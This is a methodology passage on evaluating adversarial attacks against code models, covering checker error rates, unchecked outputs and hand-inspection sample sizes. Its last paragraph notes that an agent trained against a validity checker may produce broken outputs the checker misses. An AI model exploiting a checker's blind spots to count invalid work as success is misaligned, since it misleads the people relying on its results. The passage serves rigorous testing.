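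Because the paper reports the number of unchecked functions, readers can calculate how much they could change the success rate. The rate over all 1,742 functions would be 86% if none of the 204 unchecked ones were valid successes, and 98% if all of them were. The paper also reports the accuracy of its three target models before the attack, which was only 64% to 65%. The success rates don't measure this accuracy because they cover only functions that the model had classified correctly.

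The checker's error rate is often the hardest item to supply. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio, 2022) compared automatic validity checks with the judgements of 220 people. The automatic checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs and agreed with people 78% of the time. A single accuracy figure like the 78% is useful, but correcting a success rate requires knowing both how often the checker rejects valid inputs and how often it accepts invalid ones.

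Testers can estimate the share of invalid inputs by inspecting a random sample by hand. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) calculated that inspecting 381 of its 38,692 altered samples would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is enough to estimate an overall rate, but the altered samples came from 34 methods. An even split of the 381 would leave about 11 per method, too few to tell which methods often produce invalid inputs.

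The sample must also include the agent's own successes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target and attack method. This matters most when an agent has been trained against the checker, because a checker that catches 80% of randomly broken functions may catch almost none of the broken functions that the agent produces. Held-out tests or human inspection can reveal these misses, but rerunning the same checker will give the same wrong answer.
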